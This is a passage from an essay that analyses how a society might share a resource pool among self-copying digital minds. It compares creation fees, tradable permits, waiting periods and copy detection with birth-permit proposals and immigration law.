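The table assumes that each lineage wants the largest income after running costs. Because a copy costs little to run, a lineage can still have a strong reason to copy when the fee looks high. A's first copy is profitable until the fee exceeds about 98.8 units. If running a copy cost a hundredth of a unit, the fee would have to be within about a hundredth of a unit of a founder's full share to make copying unprofitable.

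In *Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, Tideman (2006) gives a similar choice to anyone who might use more than their share of nature. They can use less, or they can compensate the people left with less than theirs. A lineage budget corresponds to using less, and a full fee to compensating the others. The other founders have the same income either way. The fee is more flexible for the lineage, since a maker with good wages can pay it out of them and leave its copy with a full 100 units.

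### Prices that go out of date

A fee fixed at 100 units works only while a founder's share is 100. If the pool's yield doubles to 2,000, a founder's share rises to 200 and the old fee covers half of it. A's first copy would then bring its lineage 81.8 units a year, the same as it would have brought in the original pool with no fee.

If a society sets the fee just high enough to discourage copying, cheaper hardware will make it too low. If running a copy cost 40 units a year, a fee of about 51 would make A's first copy unprofitable. Once the running cost fell to 1 unit, A's lineage would gain 39 units a year by making the copy and paying the same fee. A fee equal to a founder's full share avoids this problem because it does not depend on the running cost to deter copying. A fixed bond becomes too high as hardware gets cheaper. If the cost of an adequate life fell from 3 units to 0.3, a bond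 of 60 would be ten times too large, and it would stop minds from making copies they could easily have supported.

A single payment at creation is the hardest to get right. The sum of 1,636 units is based on a constant yield, savings that earn 5 percent forever, and a copy that runs forever. If the yield grew by 2 percent a year, the right sum would be about 2,727 units. If the yield stayed the same but interest fell to 2 percent, it would be about 4,091. A copy that ran for one month would cost the other founders only about 6.8 units. Nobody would pay 1,636 units to run a copy for a month, and a maker who had already paid would have little reason to stop the copy when the job was done.

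These problems mostly disappear if the fee is a fraction of the pool instead of a number of units. A society could divide the pool's yield each year by the number of founding lineages and charge makers that share by the day. In the example, the fee is about 0.27 units a day for each copy. The remaining weakness is that the maker must keep paying.

### Permits that makers can trade

A fee sets the price of a copy and lets makers decide how many to create, while a quota sets the number and lets the price adjust. Fixing the number is safer for something that can multiply within days. If a society charged 90 units when it should have charged 100, a maker might create 20 copies before anyone corrected the mistake. If it instead issued ten permits and misjudged their value, there would still be only ten copies.

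*Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes at length a 1964 proposal by the economist Kenneth Boulding for birth permits. Every girl approaching adulthood would receive certificates for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady. Each certificate would cover a tenth of a child, so a woman would need ten for each birth. She could buy, inherit or be given more. Boulding expected the rich and people who loved having children to buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts, and so on". The rich would then have many children and become poorer, while the poor would have few and become richer. He admitted his proposal met with "only amusement".

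Suppose the ten founders decide that their pool should support twenty minds, and each founder receives one permit to make a copy. Each mind's share is then 50 units a year. A permit is worth 49 units a year to whoever uses it, because the copy draws 50 and costs 1 to run. If A rents the other nine permits at that price, its lineage of eleven draws 550 units, pays 441 for the permits and 11 in running costs, and has 98 left. Each of the other founders gets 50 from the pool and 49 from A, and also has 98 left after running costs.

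Founder J, the human, nearly doubles its income by renting out a permit it could not have used. Even a founder that disliked A's copies would be better off renting out its permit, because leaving it unused would give each of the nineteen minds only 52.6 units. One justification for such payments comes from Brown (1926), who suggested in *Land Rent as a Function of Population Growth* that a family with few children "in effect produces land" for the next generation by keeping down the number of people who must use it.

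The founders would still need a way to choose the number twenty. Boulding could aim for a steady population because people die, and 2.2 children per woman would roughly replace them. Minds that do not age need no replacements, so a society that wanted a steady population would issue no permits. If it wanted more minds, it would have to weigh the number of lives against the income of each mind. In the example, it could go no higher than fifty, because equal shares would then be 20 units, the least J needs.

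### Who buys and who sells

Critics of Boulding's plan worried that it would hurt the poor. De la Croix and Gosseries tested this with a model of parents who earn high or low wages and care about their own consumption, the number of their children and the chance that each child will become skilled. Raising a child takes a fixed part of a parent's time, which costs a high earner more in lost wages, while education costs everyone the same amount of money. Low earners therefore have more children and spend less on educating each one.

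The government then gives each parent ν permits, where ν is the number of children per person that it wants. A parent with n children gains p(ν − n), where p is the price of a permit, or loses money if n is greater than ν. If ν is only slightly below the current birth rate, permits are cheap. Low earners still want more children than high earners do, so they buy permits from high earners, which widens the income gap. If ν is much lower, permits are expensive and take up a larger share of low incomes than of high ones. Low earners then have fewer children than high earners and sell their spare permits to them, as Boulding predicted.

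To see which case was more likely, de la Croix and Gosseries fitted the model to data from 158 countries, treating each country as a household. The average birth rate was 1.38 children per person. A target of 1.2 gave a permit price of about 21, and a target of 1 gave a price of about 56. Trade began to favour poor countries at a price of about 45. Poor countries gained more than rich ones under both targets, mostly because their birth rates fell most and their parents had more time to work. The gains were well below 1 percent of income. De la Croix and Gosseries warn that governments would find a mild target easier to adopt, but that trade is more likely to hurt the poor under such a target.

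That warning matters less for copying. Poor parents in the model want more children because they give up less income to raise them, but a copy takes up nobody's time and costs 1 unit to run, no matter who made it. The buyers would probably be firms with work for copies to do and minds that place a high value on having many copies of themselves. Digital minds with neither reason to copy, and humans like J, would sell their permits even at a low price.

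The first allocation of permits matters more. De la Croix and Gosseries (2009), in *Population policy through tradable procreation entitlements*, also tried giving each country permits in proportion to its existing birth rate. Poor countries tend to have higher birth rates, so they received more permits, and their gains in income rose by about half. De la Croix and Gosseries conclude more generally that tradable permits would not necessarily make incomes less equal. Giving lineages permits in proportion to their existing numbers would instead reward whoever had copied fastest. An auction would avoid choosing an allocation, though its effect on inequality would depend on how the government spent the proceeds.

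In the model, more expensive permits also improve education, because parents who have fewer children can spend more on each. A policy that encourages births has the opposite effect. A copy needs no schooling, but its maker decides how much to spend on its hardware, backups and free time. A permit costs the same for a neglected copy as for a well-kept one, so it gives a maker some reason to run fewer copies and treat them better.

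This works only if the maker can't reuse a permit after erasing a copy. David Heer's 1975 revision of Boulding's plan would have given a woman whose child died before age eighteen enough certificates to have another. That rule is humane for human parents, but a firm that got its permit back whenever a copy stopped could erase last year's copy to make room for a better one. If the permit instead expired with the copy, the firm would have to buy a new permit to replace a copy it erased. Society could keep the population from shrinking by issuing new permits equally to everyone, so that a maker gained no more than anyone else when its own copy ended.

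A quota could also allow fewer permits for the digital minds that are most likely to matter morally or to suffer severe mistreatment. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that a society could concentrate on such minds, and that it could greatly reduce the creation and mistreatment of digital minds without banning them. Designers of such a scheme would have little expertise to draw on. *Digital minds governance*, which is based on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, says the subject "barely exists as a field".

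### Tideman's charge on growing nations

Tideman's charge for population growth applies to whole nations. A nation that grew faster than average would have to pay the others. If every nation grew at the same rate, none would owe another anything, and each could decide how to divide the cost of children between parents and everyone else.

Between lineages, the charge would work much like a fee paid into the pool. If each of the ten founders made one copy, all the lineages would have grown equally, so no money would change hands and each lineage would have 100 units for two minds. The charge would still discourage copying, because a founder that made no copy would receive compensation from the others and have 100 units to itself.

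Tideman would subtract the benefits of a larger population from the charge, because things like books and software cost a lot to make but little to supply to each additional user. Suppose that A's copy writes free software that each of the nine other founders values at 5 units a year. Together they lose 81.8 units to dilution and gain 45 from the software, so A owes them 36.8. If they each valued the software at 10 units, they would gain 90, which is more than they lose, and A would owe nothing.

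It is unclear whether this discount should be larger for copies than for children. A thousand copies of one programmer may write much the same programs, at least until their lives diverge, so they may contribute fewer new ideas than a thousand children eventually would. But makers can choose which mind to copy, and a hundred copies of an excellent chemist, each working on a different problem, could be worth far more to others than a hundred average newcomers.

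Somebody would have to estimate these benefits, and makers would have an incentive to exaggerate them. Tideman would hire appraisers to value natural resources. If experts could not settle a dispute, nations would vote, with votes weighted by population. Lineages could not safely settle disputes this way, because a large enough lineage could vote to cancel its own bill.

### Copies born in debt

A single payment of 1,636 units is more than sixteen years of A's income after running costs. A rich firm could pay it immediately, so charging the whole fee in advance would limit copying to the rich. Yearly payments remove most of this barrier because the copy's own share is enough to cover them, so A needs no savings.

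The drawback is that the copy starts out in debt. It is entitled to 90.9 units a year but must hand over 81.8, leaving 9.1, while A, who made the decision, still has 90.9. If the copy instead took on the whole debt of 1,636 units and lived on 3 units a year, it would need about 55 years to pay it off, and until then it could use little of its equal share.

Tideman argues that it would be unjust to give the people of a fast-growing nation smaller shares because their parents had too many children. Their rights belong to them as persons and do not depend on their parents' restraint. It is hard to charge the nation without charging the children, because a nation that pays every year pays partly out of its grown children's taxes. Similarly, if a whole lineage owes the creation fee, the copies help to pay for their own creation. De la Croix and Gosseries raise the same concern about enforcement,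 and would design the fines for unlicensed births to avoid affecting the children.

If only the maker may pay, A would have 9.1 units left after its first copy and couldn't afford a second, while a mind with a large outside income could continue. Protecting copies from debt in this way therefore favours rich makers, but letting poorer minds pay later shifts the cost to their copies. As a compromise, each member of a lineage could pay an equal part of the fee, as long as it kept enough for an adequate life. The result would be the same as an equally divided lineage budget with a guaranteed minimum.

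Where permit prices were high, Boulding proposed grants to "the deserving but impecunious" so that they could have children. For digital minds, this would require an official to decide which characters deserved to be copied, a power that few people would want a government to have. Allocating some permits by lottery would avoid that judgement. Most new minds would still be copies of those that could afford permits. Founders who had sold their permits would have been paid for their lost income but not for living among the copies.

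### Makers that go bankrupt

An employer that made 90 copies would owe the pool 9,000 units a year. If it went bankrupt and the copies kept their right to equal shares, each of the hundred minds would be left with 10 units, and the founders would lose nine tenths of their income because somebody else's business had failed. If the copies' shares lapsed instead, the founders would keep 100 units each, but the copies, which also did nothing to cause the failure, would drop from 100 units to whatever their bonds provided, perhaps 3.

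The employer could avoid both outcomes by paying in advance. At 5 percent interest, a deposit of 2,000 units would cover one copy's fee forever, so the 90 copies would require 180,000 units. Few employers could afford that, and those with useful but short jobs would give up. A smaller advance, such as one year's fees, would at least give the copies time to look for work or a new host before their income fell.

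Bostrom and Shulman hold that the duty to consider an AI's welfare falls on its original developer as well as on whoever starts a particular instance. A society could go further and make the developer pay when the maker of a copy can't. Developers would then have a reason to check who was running copies of their AIs and whether those makers had enough money. They might also refuse to deal with small makers, which would again leave copying to the rich.

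### Useful copies that nobody makes

A fee of 100 units a year does not restrict a founder to only the most profitable copies of itself. A's lineage pays 100 into the pool for the copy and draws 100 out for it. If the copy can earn 30 units a year by working, the lineage is 29 units better off after the copy's running cost. The fee takes away only the part of the gain that came from the other founders.

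The fee is a barrier for an employer, who would pay 100 units to the copy, which keeps them, and get work worth 30. The employer will not make the copy, even though it would have cost only 1 unit to run. If the copy had no share of the pool, the employer could give it an endowment of 60 units, which costs 3 units a year in lost interest, and still make a good profit. The founders would lose nothing, and the copy would have an adequate life but far less than the founders. Whether a society should allow this depends on how much it values equal shares compared with lives that are worth living but poor.

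Some copies, such as one that does basic research, are useful mainly to people who don't pay for them. Tideman's discount would lower the fee for such a copy. Under a quota, its maker would have to outbid a firm that could sell everything its own copy produced. Heer wanted to let the government buy birth permits, partly to make up for unlicensed births. A government could also buy permits for copies that do research, and in the founders' example each permit would cost 49 units a year.

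## Waiting periods and entry quotas

Immigration law can protect existing residents without charging anyone, either by delaying newcomers' claims to benefits or by limiting how many people may enter each year. The society could apply either rule to Founder A's copies. It might give a copy no share for its first ten years, or it might let the ten founders make only one copy a year in total.

### What a ten-year wait is worth

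At 5 percent interest, 61 units saved today grow to about 100 in ten years. A permanent share that begins in ten years is therefore worth about 61 percent as much as one that begins now.

| Length of wait | Value left at 2 percent interest | Value left at 5 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 95% |
| 5 years | 91% | 78% |
| 10 years | 82% | 61% |
| 20 years | 67% | 38% |
| 50 years | 37% | 9% |
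| 100 years | 14% | 0.8% |

A ten-year wait would cut the value of the extra income from a copy by 39 percent, but A would still make copies. Under fresh shares, A's first copy brings the lineage 81.8 more units a year. That income is worth 1,636 units today, and running the copy forever costs 20. With a ten-year wait, the income is worth about 1,005 units, fifty times the cost. The first copy would be worth making unless the wait lasted more than about 90 years. With a ten-year wait, if only A made copies and it kept them all running during that time, it would stop at 64 copies instead of 85.

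An ageless mind also loses less by waiting than a human does. A migrant who expects to live another twenty years but must wait ten for a lifelong payment loses 62 percent of its value.

A waiting period still has some uses. A copy that runs for a month never draws a share, so nobody can profit by making copies just before a payment and deleting them afterwards. The other founders also keep 100 units each for ten years, with warning of any drop. If A made 85 copies on one day, everyone could work out the date on which shares would fall to 10.5 units.

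Somebody has to support the copy while it waits. If an adequate life costs 3 units a year, an endowment of about 23 units would support it through a ten-year wait, compared with 60 units for a copy that never gets a share.

### Paused copies and fast copies

A wait uses even less of the maker's resources if the copy is paused throughout. A paused copy takes up storage but uses no computing power, so A could store 85 copies for ten years and wake them on the day their shares began. A would then have no reason to stop at 64. If storage took a thousandth of a unit a year, the first copy would still bring A a net gain after a wait of two centuries. A could also store copies as a precaution, so that they had already served their wait when it needed them.

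Fast copies have the opposite problem. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. They argue that the value of a longer life depends on subjective time, the time the mind experiences. A copy that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience a ten-year wait as ten thousand years. If cost rose in proportion to speed, running it would take about 1,000 units a year, as much as the whole pool yields. Few makers would pay that for a copy's enjoyment, so the copies with the longest subjective waits would probably be workers whose employers wanted them fast.

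A society could count the ten years differently:

| What counts towards the wait | A copy that stays paused | A copy run a thousand times faster than a human |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Gets a share after ten years | Gets a share after ten thousand subjective years |
| Running time | Never gets a share | Gets a share in less than four days |
| Work done | Never gets a share | Gets a share in less than four days, if it has enough work |

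If the wait is measured in running time, a maker can complete it quickly with few resources by running the copy fast. Ten subjective years take about 10 units at any speed within the range where resource use rises in proportion to speed, and A's lineage would recover that from its first copy's share in about six weeks. The rule could also be cruel, because a maker in a hurry might run a copy through ten subjective years with nothing to do. A society that wanted copies to be present throughout the wait would have to require ten years of running time and credit no more than one of them per calendar year.

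American law already counts work toward eligibility in some cases. According to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Eligibility for Noncitizens*, permanent residents can qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, after a five-year wait or with credit for 40 quarters (about ten years) of work.

A work requirement at least ensures that somebody found the copy useful, but it gives employers power over copies that need the credit and excludes copies that spend their time on things nobody will pay for. Counting earnings instead of hours would stop fast copies from qualifying within days, but it would keep copies out almost permanently if their wages fell to the cost of running them.

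### Reduced benefits in Denmark

From July 2002, Denmark paid lower cash benefits to immigrants from outside the European Union and four closely linked countries until they had lived in Denmark for seven years. Married couples with children lost the most, about half of their benefits. The waiting period ended in January 2012 and returned in 2015, when the government advertised it in Lebanese newspapers to discourage refugees.

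Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2019), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, used Danish population records to compare immigrants from outside the European Union with those from inside it, whose benefits had not changed. They found that the scheme reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7 percent of the non-EU immigrants already in Denmark. The full effect took four years to appear and four years to disappear after the repeal. Immigrants with asylum or family permits accounted for the entire reduction. People who came to work or study could not claim the benefits, and their numbers did not fall. The journal version, Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), reports an elasticity of 1.3, meaning that a 1 percent cut in benefits reduces net immigration by about 1.3 percent.

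Adema, in a comment on *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, argues that this estimate is far too high. Agersnap and colleagues measured immigration by the yearly change in the number of immigrants aged thirty or over, which also rises when somebody who arrived at twenty turns thirty. When Adema counted arrivals and departures instead, the average shortfall between 2002 and 2011 fell from 3,900 people a year to 1,900. Denmark had also received many Iraqis and Afghans, whose migration to the whole Nordic region fell sharply after 2001. In 2002 Denmark also abolished the form of protection it had given to more than half of asylum seekers the year before.

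After accounting for the changing mix of home countries, Adema estimated elasticities of 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of residents, neither reliably different from zero. The estimate for asylum applications was higher, at 0.77, but very uncertain. Denmark did not become more popular with migrants after it restored full benefits in 2012. Other restrictions took effect at the same time as the 2002 reform, so Adema treats the estimates based on that reform as upper bounds. Halving benefits for seven years may therefore have deterred few people.

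Even a reliable Danish estimate would be a poor guide to copying. Migrants choosing where to go would themselves live on the lower benefits, but a firm that makes copies does not live on the copies' income. An employer that wants copies for their work resembles the migrants who came to work, whose numbers did not fall when benefits did. Danish terms would also be milder than a ten-year wait. At 5 percent interest, a copy that drew half a share for seven years and a full share afterwards would keep about 86 percent of the value of a full share paid from the start.

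One Danish finding probably applies to digital minds too. Agersnap and colleagues think that the scheme changed which country migrants chose, not whether they migrated, so Denmark's savings became other countries' costs. They warn that governments could compete to offer newcomers less and less. Makers could likewise create copies wherever shares began soonest, and they could do so much more easily than a family can migrate.

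### Five years without federal benefits

The United States Congress imposed a waiting period in 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*, most immigrants who enter with permanent residence or a similar status must then wait five years before they can receive federal benefits for people with low incomes. Refugees, people with asylum, veterans, serving soldiers and their close families do not have to wait.

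The bar also doesn't apply to emergency medical care, disaster relief, school meals, vaccinations, or soup kitchens and shelters that protect life or safety. A similar rule for copies would give each one enough for an adequate life from its first day and delay the rest of its share.

People who complete the waiting period may still not receive a payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncitizen Eligibility for Federal Public Assistance* (2016) explained that permanent residents could receive cash assistance for families after five years only if their state chose to offer it. Congress can also change the rules for people who have already qualified. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, many refugees and people with asylum lose Medicaid eligibility from October 2026. Nebraska's health department warns that current members may lose coverage on 1 October even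 if their renewal date is later.

Copies would have more reason than immigrants to worry that their wait will be extended. When the wait for A's 85 copies ended, each of the other founders would lose almost nine tenths of its income, so those founders would have a strong reason to extend it. The copies could not stop them if they had no vote until they had a share. A maker who expected this would value a delayed share at less than 61 percent of an immediate one, and the uncertainty might prevent some copying. Copies that had already been made would bear the loss from an extension.

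### Paying by years of residence

Alaska tried to make length of residence count permanently. Its first plan for sharing oil income, passed in 1980, gave every adult one dividend unit, worth $50, for each year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Somebody who had lived there since 1959 would receive $1,050. Two people who had moved to Alaska in 1978 sued.

In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found Alaska's dividend plan unconstitutional. Chief Justice Burger's opinion distinguished the plan from a waiting period, after which all residents have the same rights. The plan instead sorted genuine residents into "permanent classes" whose number grew every year. It also treated people born in Alaska unequally, since someone born in 1962 would receive $100 less than someone born in 1960.

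Alaska said it wanted to reward past contributions. The Court replied that this reasoning would let a state set university fees, taxes or access to government jobs by length of residence. Justice Brennan added that how long people have lived somewhere is weak evidence of what they have contributed. Justice O'Connor thought that rewarding contributions could be reasonable but objected that the plan treated settlers from other states as inferior to earlier residents.

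A seniority scale would raise a copy's income a little each year. Suppose the founders have twenty years of credit when A makes a single copy. In its first year, the copy would have 1 unit of credit against 21 for each founder, and would draw 4.7 units of income. It would draw 32 in its tenth year and 77 in its hundredth, when each founder would still draw 92. The copy would never catch up, whereas under a ten-year waiting period it would draw 90.9 once the wait ended, the same as everyone else.

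The copy could also object that it isn't a newcomer, since it remembers A's twenty years. But A made those contributions only once, so giving each copy full credit would reward the same work many times. It would also make the scale useless, because every copy would start with as much seniority as its originator.

Alaska also argued that residents who expected to share the income equally with a much larger population might push for quick, risky returns and rapid use of the state's resources. The Court did not deny this, but held that it could not justify extra payments for residence during the 21 years before the law existed. The founders would face the same temptation. At 5 percent interest their pool is worth 20,000 units, or 2,000 for each of the ten if they sold it now. If A's 85 copies were about to receive fresh shares, each founder's future income would be worth only about 211 units,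 so the other nine would do better to sell the pool and divide the money. A ten-year wait would raise that value to about 901 units, still less than half of what each would get from a sale.

### A fixed number of copies each year

A quota directly limits the number of claimants. If the founders allow one copy a year, equal shares fall to 50 units after ten years and 20 after forty. Founder J, who needs 20, would have enough for forty years instead of a few days. After that, the society would have to stop admitting copies or admit only enough to replace minds that had ended. A yearly quota delays the shortage, much as a waiting period does, but it also prevents a huge group from arriving together.

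If makers want more copies than the quota allows, the society has to decide whose requests to grant. A queue would favour whoever applied earliest, and software could file a million applications in the first second. If only existing minds could join the queue, makers would create copies, pause them and then apply, leaving many stored minds waiting for permission to run.

A lottery needs a limit on tickets, such as one per lineage, which gives every lineage an equal chance each year. If every mind gets a ticket instead, a lineage that wins early has more tickets in later draws. With ten lineages, each could still expect a tenth of all minds in the long run, but there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one would end up with more than 30 percent.

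The economist Gary Becker, writing in the Becker-Posner Archive (2005), proposed selling the right to immigrate. The United States might charge $50,000, for example, and accept all applicants willing to pay, so the price would determine how many people came. Becker did not think the country could keep even immigrants who had entered illegally from claiming benefits. He expected free immigration to attract many people because of those benefits, and these people would then vote on future spending.

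Auctioning places for copies would come close to covering their cost to the pool. If the founders sold one place a year, the first copy would draw income worth about 890 units over its lifetime. A firm that could collect everything above the copy's running cost would bid up to about 870.

Under Becker's proposal, migrants would pay for their own entry, and the highest bidders would often be those who expected to gain the most from moving. A copy cannot bid before it exists, so its maker bids on its behalf. A firm that planned to take 90% of its copy's income could outbid an originator that planned to let its copy keep it all. An auction would therefore tend to give places to the makers that took the most from their copies, unless the society also limited what makers could take.

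### The rush before a limit

Announcing a quota or a waiting period could set off a rush to make copies before it takes effect, as announcing Drexler's Inheritance Day would have. Congress applied the five-year bar to everyone who entered on or after 22 August 1996, the day the law was enacted. The Danish parliament passed its scheme in June 2002 and applied it to people who arrived after 1 July. A few weeks' notice gives a family little time to move between countries, but a lineage that can double every day could make many copies in that time.

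Drexler's remedy of backdating the limit would work here only if the society could tell when each copy was made. The society could instead subtract the copies made in the rush from later quotas. If makers created twenty copies before a limit of one a year began, it could allow no more for twenty years. Total numbers would then return to the planned path, but the lineages that had rushed would hold all twenty places while the others waited. It would be fairer to subtract the copies only from the future places of the lineages that made them.

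### Where copies differ from migrants

A quota on copies is easier to defend than a quota on migrants. A country that refuses a migrant may send an existing person back to poverty or danger, but if a quota prevents A from making a copy, no copy exists to object. A still loses something it wanted, and people who value the creation of good new lives will think the world has lost something too.

The advantage disappears once someone breaks the quota. A country can send home a migrant who entered illegally, but a copy has no earlier home to return to. Enforcing the quota against the copy would mean pausing or ending it, so penalties should fall on its maker instead.

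Waiting periods are harder to defend for copies than for migrants. Most migrants can learn about the wait before they move and decide whether to accept it, and many had some claim to support in the country they left. A copy never had that choice. It remembers the originator's decision to make a copy, but the wait applies only to the copy. Its closest equivalent to support from a former country is the originator's own share.

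A society could use that share to support the copy during the wait. The copy would live on A's lineage budget for ten years and then receive its own share, so A and one copy would have 50 units a year each during the wait and 90.9 each afterwards. If A made 85 copies, each member of the lineage would have 1.16 units a year until the wait ended. Human children are in a similar position, since their parents support them until they can claim as adults. Alaska's 1980 plan paid nobody under eighteen. A copy is mature on its first day, however, so the wait would have to be justified by the burden on others rather than the copy's age.

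Some arguments for favouring existing residents do not apply to copies. One purpose of a residence requirement is to show that a newcomer belongs to the community, but a copy of A already knows the language, the laws and the neighbours as well as A does. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that communities may favour their own members over equally deserving outsiders, as states do when they give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. They point out that this would not exclude digital minds already part of social life, for example as advisers or factory workers. They also ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

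American law can treat newcomers differently depending on where they come from. According to the law journal note *Durational Residency Requirements*, the Supreme Court has said that Congress may discourage foreigners from entering the country, but states may not burden citizens who move between them. A copy that A makes at home is closer to a citizen or a citizen's child, while one that a foreign firm sends in from its own machines is more like a migrant, and the place it came from may still owe it something.

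The case for protecting people who would otherwise lose nearly everything does carry over. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving highly efficient digital minds all resources with giving them 99.99 percent and leaving humans 0.01 percent. They think the split would be almost as good for the digital minds, and humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. In the founders' example, guaranteeing J 20 units a year takes a fiftieth of the pool. This privilege is much smaller than seniority for all ten founders, and it would end when J dies.

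A waiting period is easier to accept than a permanent difference in rank because everyone who stays long enough becomes equal. But copies may not last that long if firms keep replacing old minds with more productive ones. If a firm replaced its copies every nine years, none would complete a ten-year wait. The other founders would also gain from each replacement, because each copy ended early would leave one fewer claimant. A society that used waiting periods would have to remove this incentive, perhaps by requiring any firm that ended a copy during its wait to pay the pool what the copy would have drawn.

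## Detecting hidden, merged and slightly altered copies

The rules so far all assume that somebody knows how many minds are running, when each one started and which mind it came from. But anyone with the hardware can make a copy in private, so a society would have to collect this information, and each rule depends on different records.

| Rule | Records it depends on | Lie that would pay |
|---|---|---|
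| Lineage budget | Which mind each copy came from | A copy claims to be an unrelated newcomer |
| Fresh share | How many separate minds are running, and for how long | One mind claims to be fifty |
| Creation fee | Every creation, and when each copy stops | A maker hides a copy |
| Waiting period | When each copy started, and how long it has run | A maker backdates a copy |

Under a lineage budget, the society can simply divide the pool among the ten founders' accounts. Ancestry affects this division only if some newcomers, such as migrants, also receive shares, because a copy of A could then pose as one. Either way, a copy needs a record of its ancestry, because if A abandons it, it has to prove that it came from A before it can claim part of A's budget.

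If each copy receives its own share, nobody has a reason to hide a copy, but one mind could pose as many to collect extra shares. Interviewing fifty claimants at once wouldn't rule this out, because a single mind running fifty times faster than usual could answer for all of them, and it would need the extra speed only during the interview. The machine owner's records would be better evidence, unless the owner takes a cut of the payments.

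### Copies that exist only on payment day

Suppose the pool pays out its 1,000 units once a year, on 1 January, to whichever minds are running that day. Running a copy for one day costs less than 0.003 units, so if only A makes copies, it would make about 1,800 instead of 85. Its lineage would collect 995 units and spend about 5 on the copies. Each of the nine other founders would receive 0.55 units, too little to run a mind for a year. A could then archive the copies until the following January.

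*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a sketch of a basic income paid out of rights to sunlight, raises the same worry about a simulated person who buys enough computing power to run a million copies of itself, exploits the smaller slices of sunlight, and then archives all but one. In the founders' example, running a million copies for a day would take about 2,740 units, more than the whole pool, but running them for an hour would take only 114.

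Paying each copy only for the time it runs removes the advantage of making brief copies. If a copy runs for one hour in the year and receives one hour's income, A gains no more from it than from an hour of a permanent copy. The society then needs to log every start and stop instead of counting copies once a year. A could still make 85 permanent copies, since the log solves only the timing problem.

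Merging is harder to deal with. In *How Robots and Monsters Might Break*, Schwitzgebel (2015) imagines a "fission/fusion monster" that splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one individual that remembers all their lives. *Strange Intelligence*, a later draft (Schwitzgebel, 2026), pairs this being with the better-known "utility monster", which benefits so much from resources that a theory that maximizes total benefit would give it everything. Theories of individual rights can resist the utility monster, but they have trouble with beings that divide and merge, because they need stable individuals to count.

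A society could make a merged mind return what its copies had drawn. If A merged with its first copy after a year, returning the copy's 90.9 units would leave A with 88.9, less than it would have had without copying. But before merging, the copy could spend its income on something A wanted. The rule would also be harsh on two minds that had lived apart for fifty years and sincerely wanted to join, since they would owe fifty years of one mind's income.

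Under a lineage budget, A and its copy gain nothing by merging except the resources saved by running one mind instead of two. Merging across lineages could still cause problems. Suppose A and founder B each make a copy, and the two copies merge into C. If C counts as a full member of both lineages, it draws 50 units from each and has 100, while A and B have 50 apiece. A copy could therefore gain resources by merging with copies from as many lineages as possible. If C counts as half a member of each lineage, all three have 66.7 units, but the ancestry record would have to allow fractions, much as a human child has half its ancestry from each parent.

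Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that a system could contain an indeterminate number of conscious subjects, or a number such as 1.34. This could matter for copies that share most of their processing on one central machine. An official giving each copy its own share would still have to settle on a number. A lineage budget provides the same total whatever the number is, although the members would still have to agree on how to divide it.

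### Copies altered to count as new

A society might make copies live on their originator's budget but give each newly designed mind its own share. If A edited its first copy until it passed as a new mind, each of them would have 90.9 units a year instead of 50, so A could spend a lot on editing and still come out ahead.

A similarity test would do little to stop a maker from disguising a copy. Exact duplicates are easy to spot, but a copy starts to change as soon as it runs. A test that could still recognise it after a year would have to allow for a year's worth of change, and a maker could evade that test by making slightly larger changes on the first day. A much looser test might wrongly match two minds that a firm had designed similarly without copying either. The easiest edit that evades the test might also harm the copy, for example by deleting its memories of its friends.

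The society could instead record how each mind was made and count anything started from A's stored state as part of A's lineage, however much the maker had changed it. A firm could still get around this rule. It could train a new program on recordings of A until it behaved like A, without using A's stored state. It could also store a finished mind, never run it, and start a thousand minds from the file. The stored mind would never have lived, so the thousand would have no originator whose budget they could share.

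Slightly altering a copy to pass it off as a new mind is useful only when a society treats copies worse than other newcomers. If every newcomer gets a fresh share, or every newcomer has to live on what its maker provides, nobody has a reason to disguise a copy. A society that wants to keep treating copies differently, perhaps because it values variety, will have to examine minds closely or accept that some disguised copies will go undetected.

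### Hidden machines and other countries

A hidden copy can't collect a share without revealing itself, so the main reason to hide one is to profit from its work. An employer has no reason to pay a creation fee of 100 units a year for a copy that earns 30, but an employer that makes the copy in secret pays 1 unit to run it and keeps 29. The other founders lose nothing from the pool, but the copy gets neither a share nor an endowment, and nobody outside can check how it lives.

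Bostrom and Shulman think that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could be given full access to a machine, search it, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. If the inspector's code were public, anyone could check how it worked. They acknowledge that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide. If inspectors are themselves minds, a society that started one for each search and ended it afterwards would create many short-lived copies and have to decide what it owed them.

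Energy use is easier to monitor than the number of minds. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a system in which everyone owns an equal slice of the Sun's output, and anyone whose solar panels collect more than their slice has to rent sunlight from other owners. The paper argues that this would be hard to evade because solar panels are hard to hide. Meters on data centres could likewise show when a lineage used more than its budget of 100 units. They would help less if each copy received a fresh share, because one mind running at fifty times normal speed may use about as much energy as fifty minds at normal speed.

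A maker could also make copies in a country that charges no fee and then bring them home. A single fee at creation would miss these copies, but a yearly fee would cover them because it is due for each year that a copy draws a share, wherever it was made. Stopping the copying is harder. Bostrom and Shulman expect that organisations of agents who share the same goals and are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group could spread across several countries and survive the actions of any one government.

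### How Linux divides processor time

For decades, operating systems have divided a scarce resource, processor time, among programs that can copy themselves. In Linux, a running program is called a process, and it can duplicate itself by "forking". The scheduler, which decides which process runs next, used to give each process a time slice, a number of clock ticks it could use before the others had their turn. If every new process had started with a full slice, a program could have kept the processor for itself by forking just before its slice ran out, stopping, and having each copy do the same.

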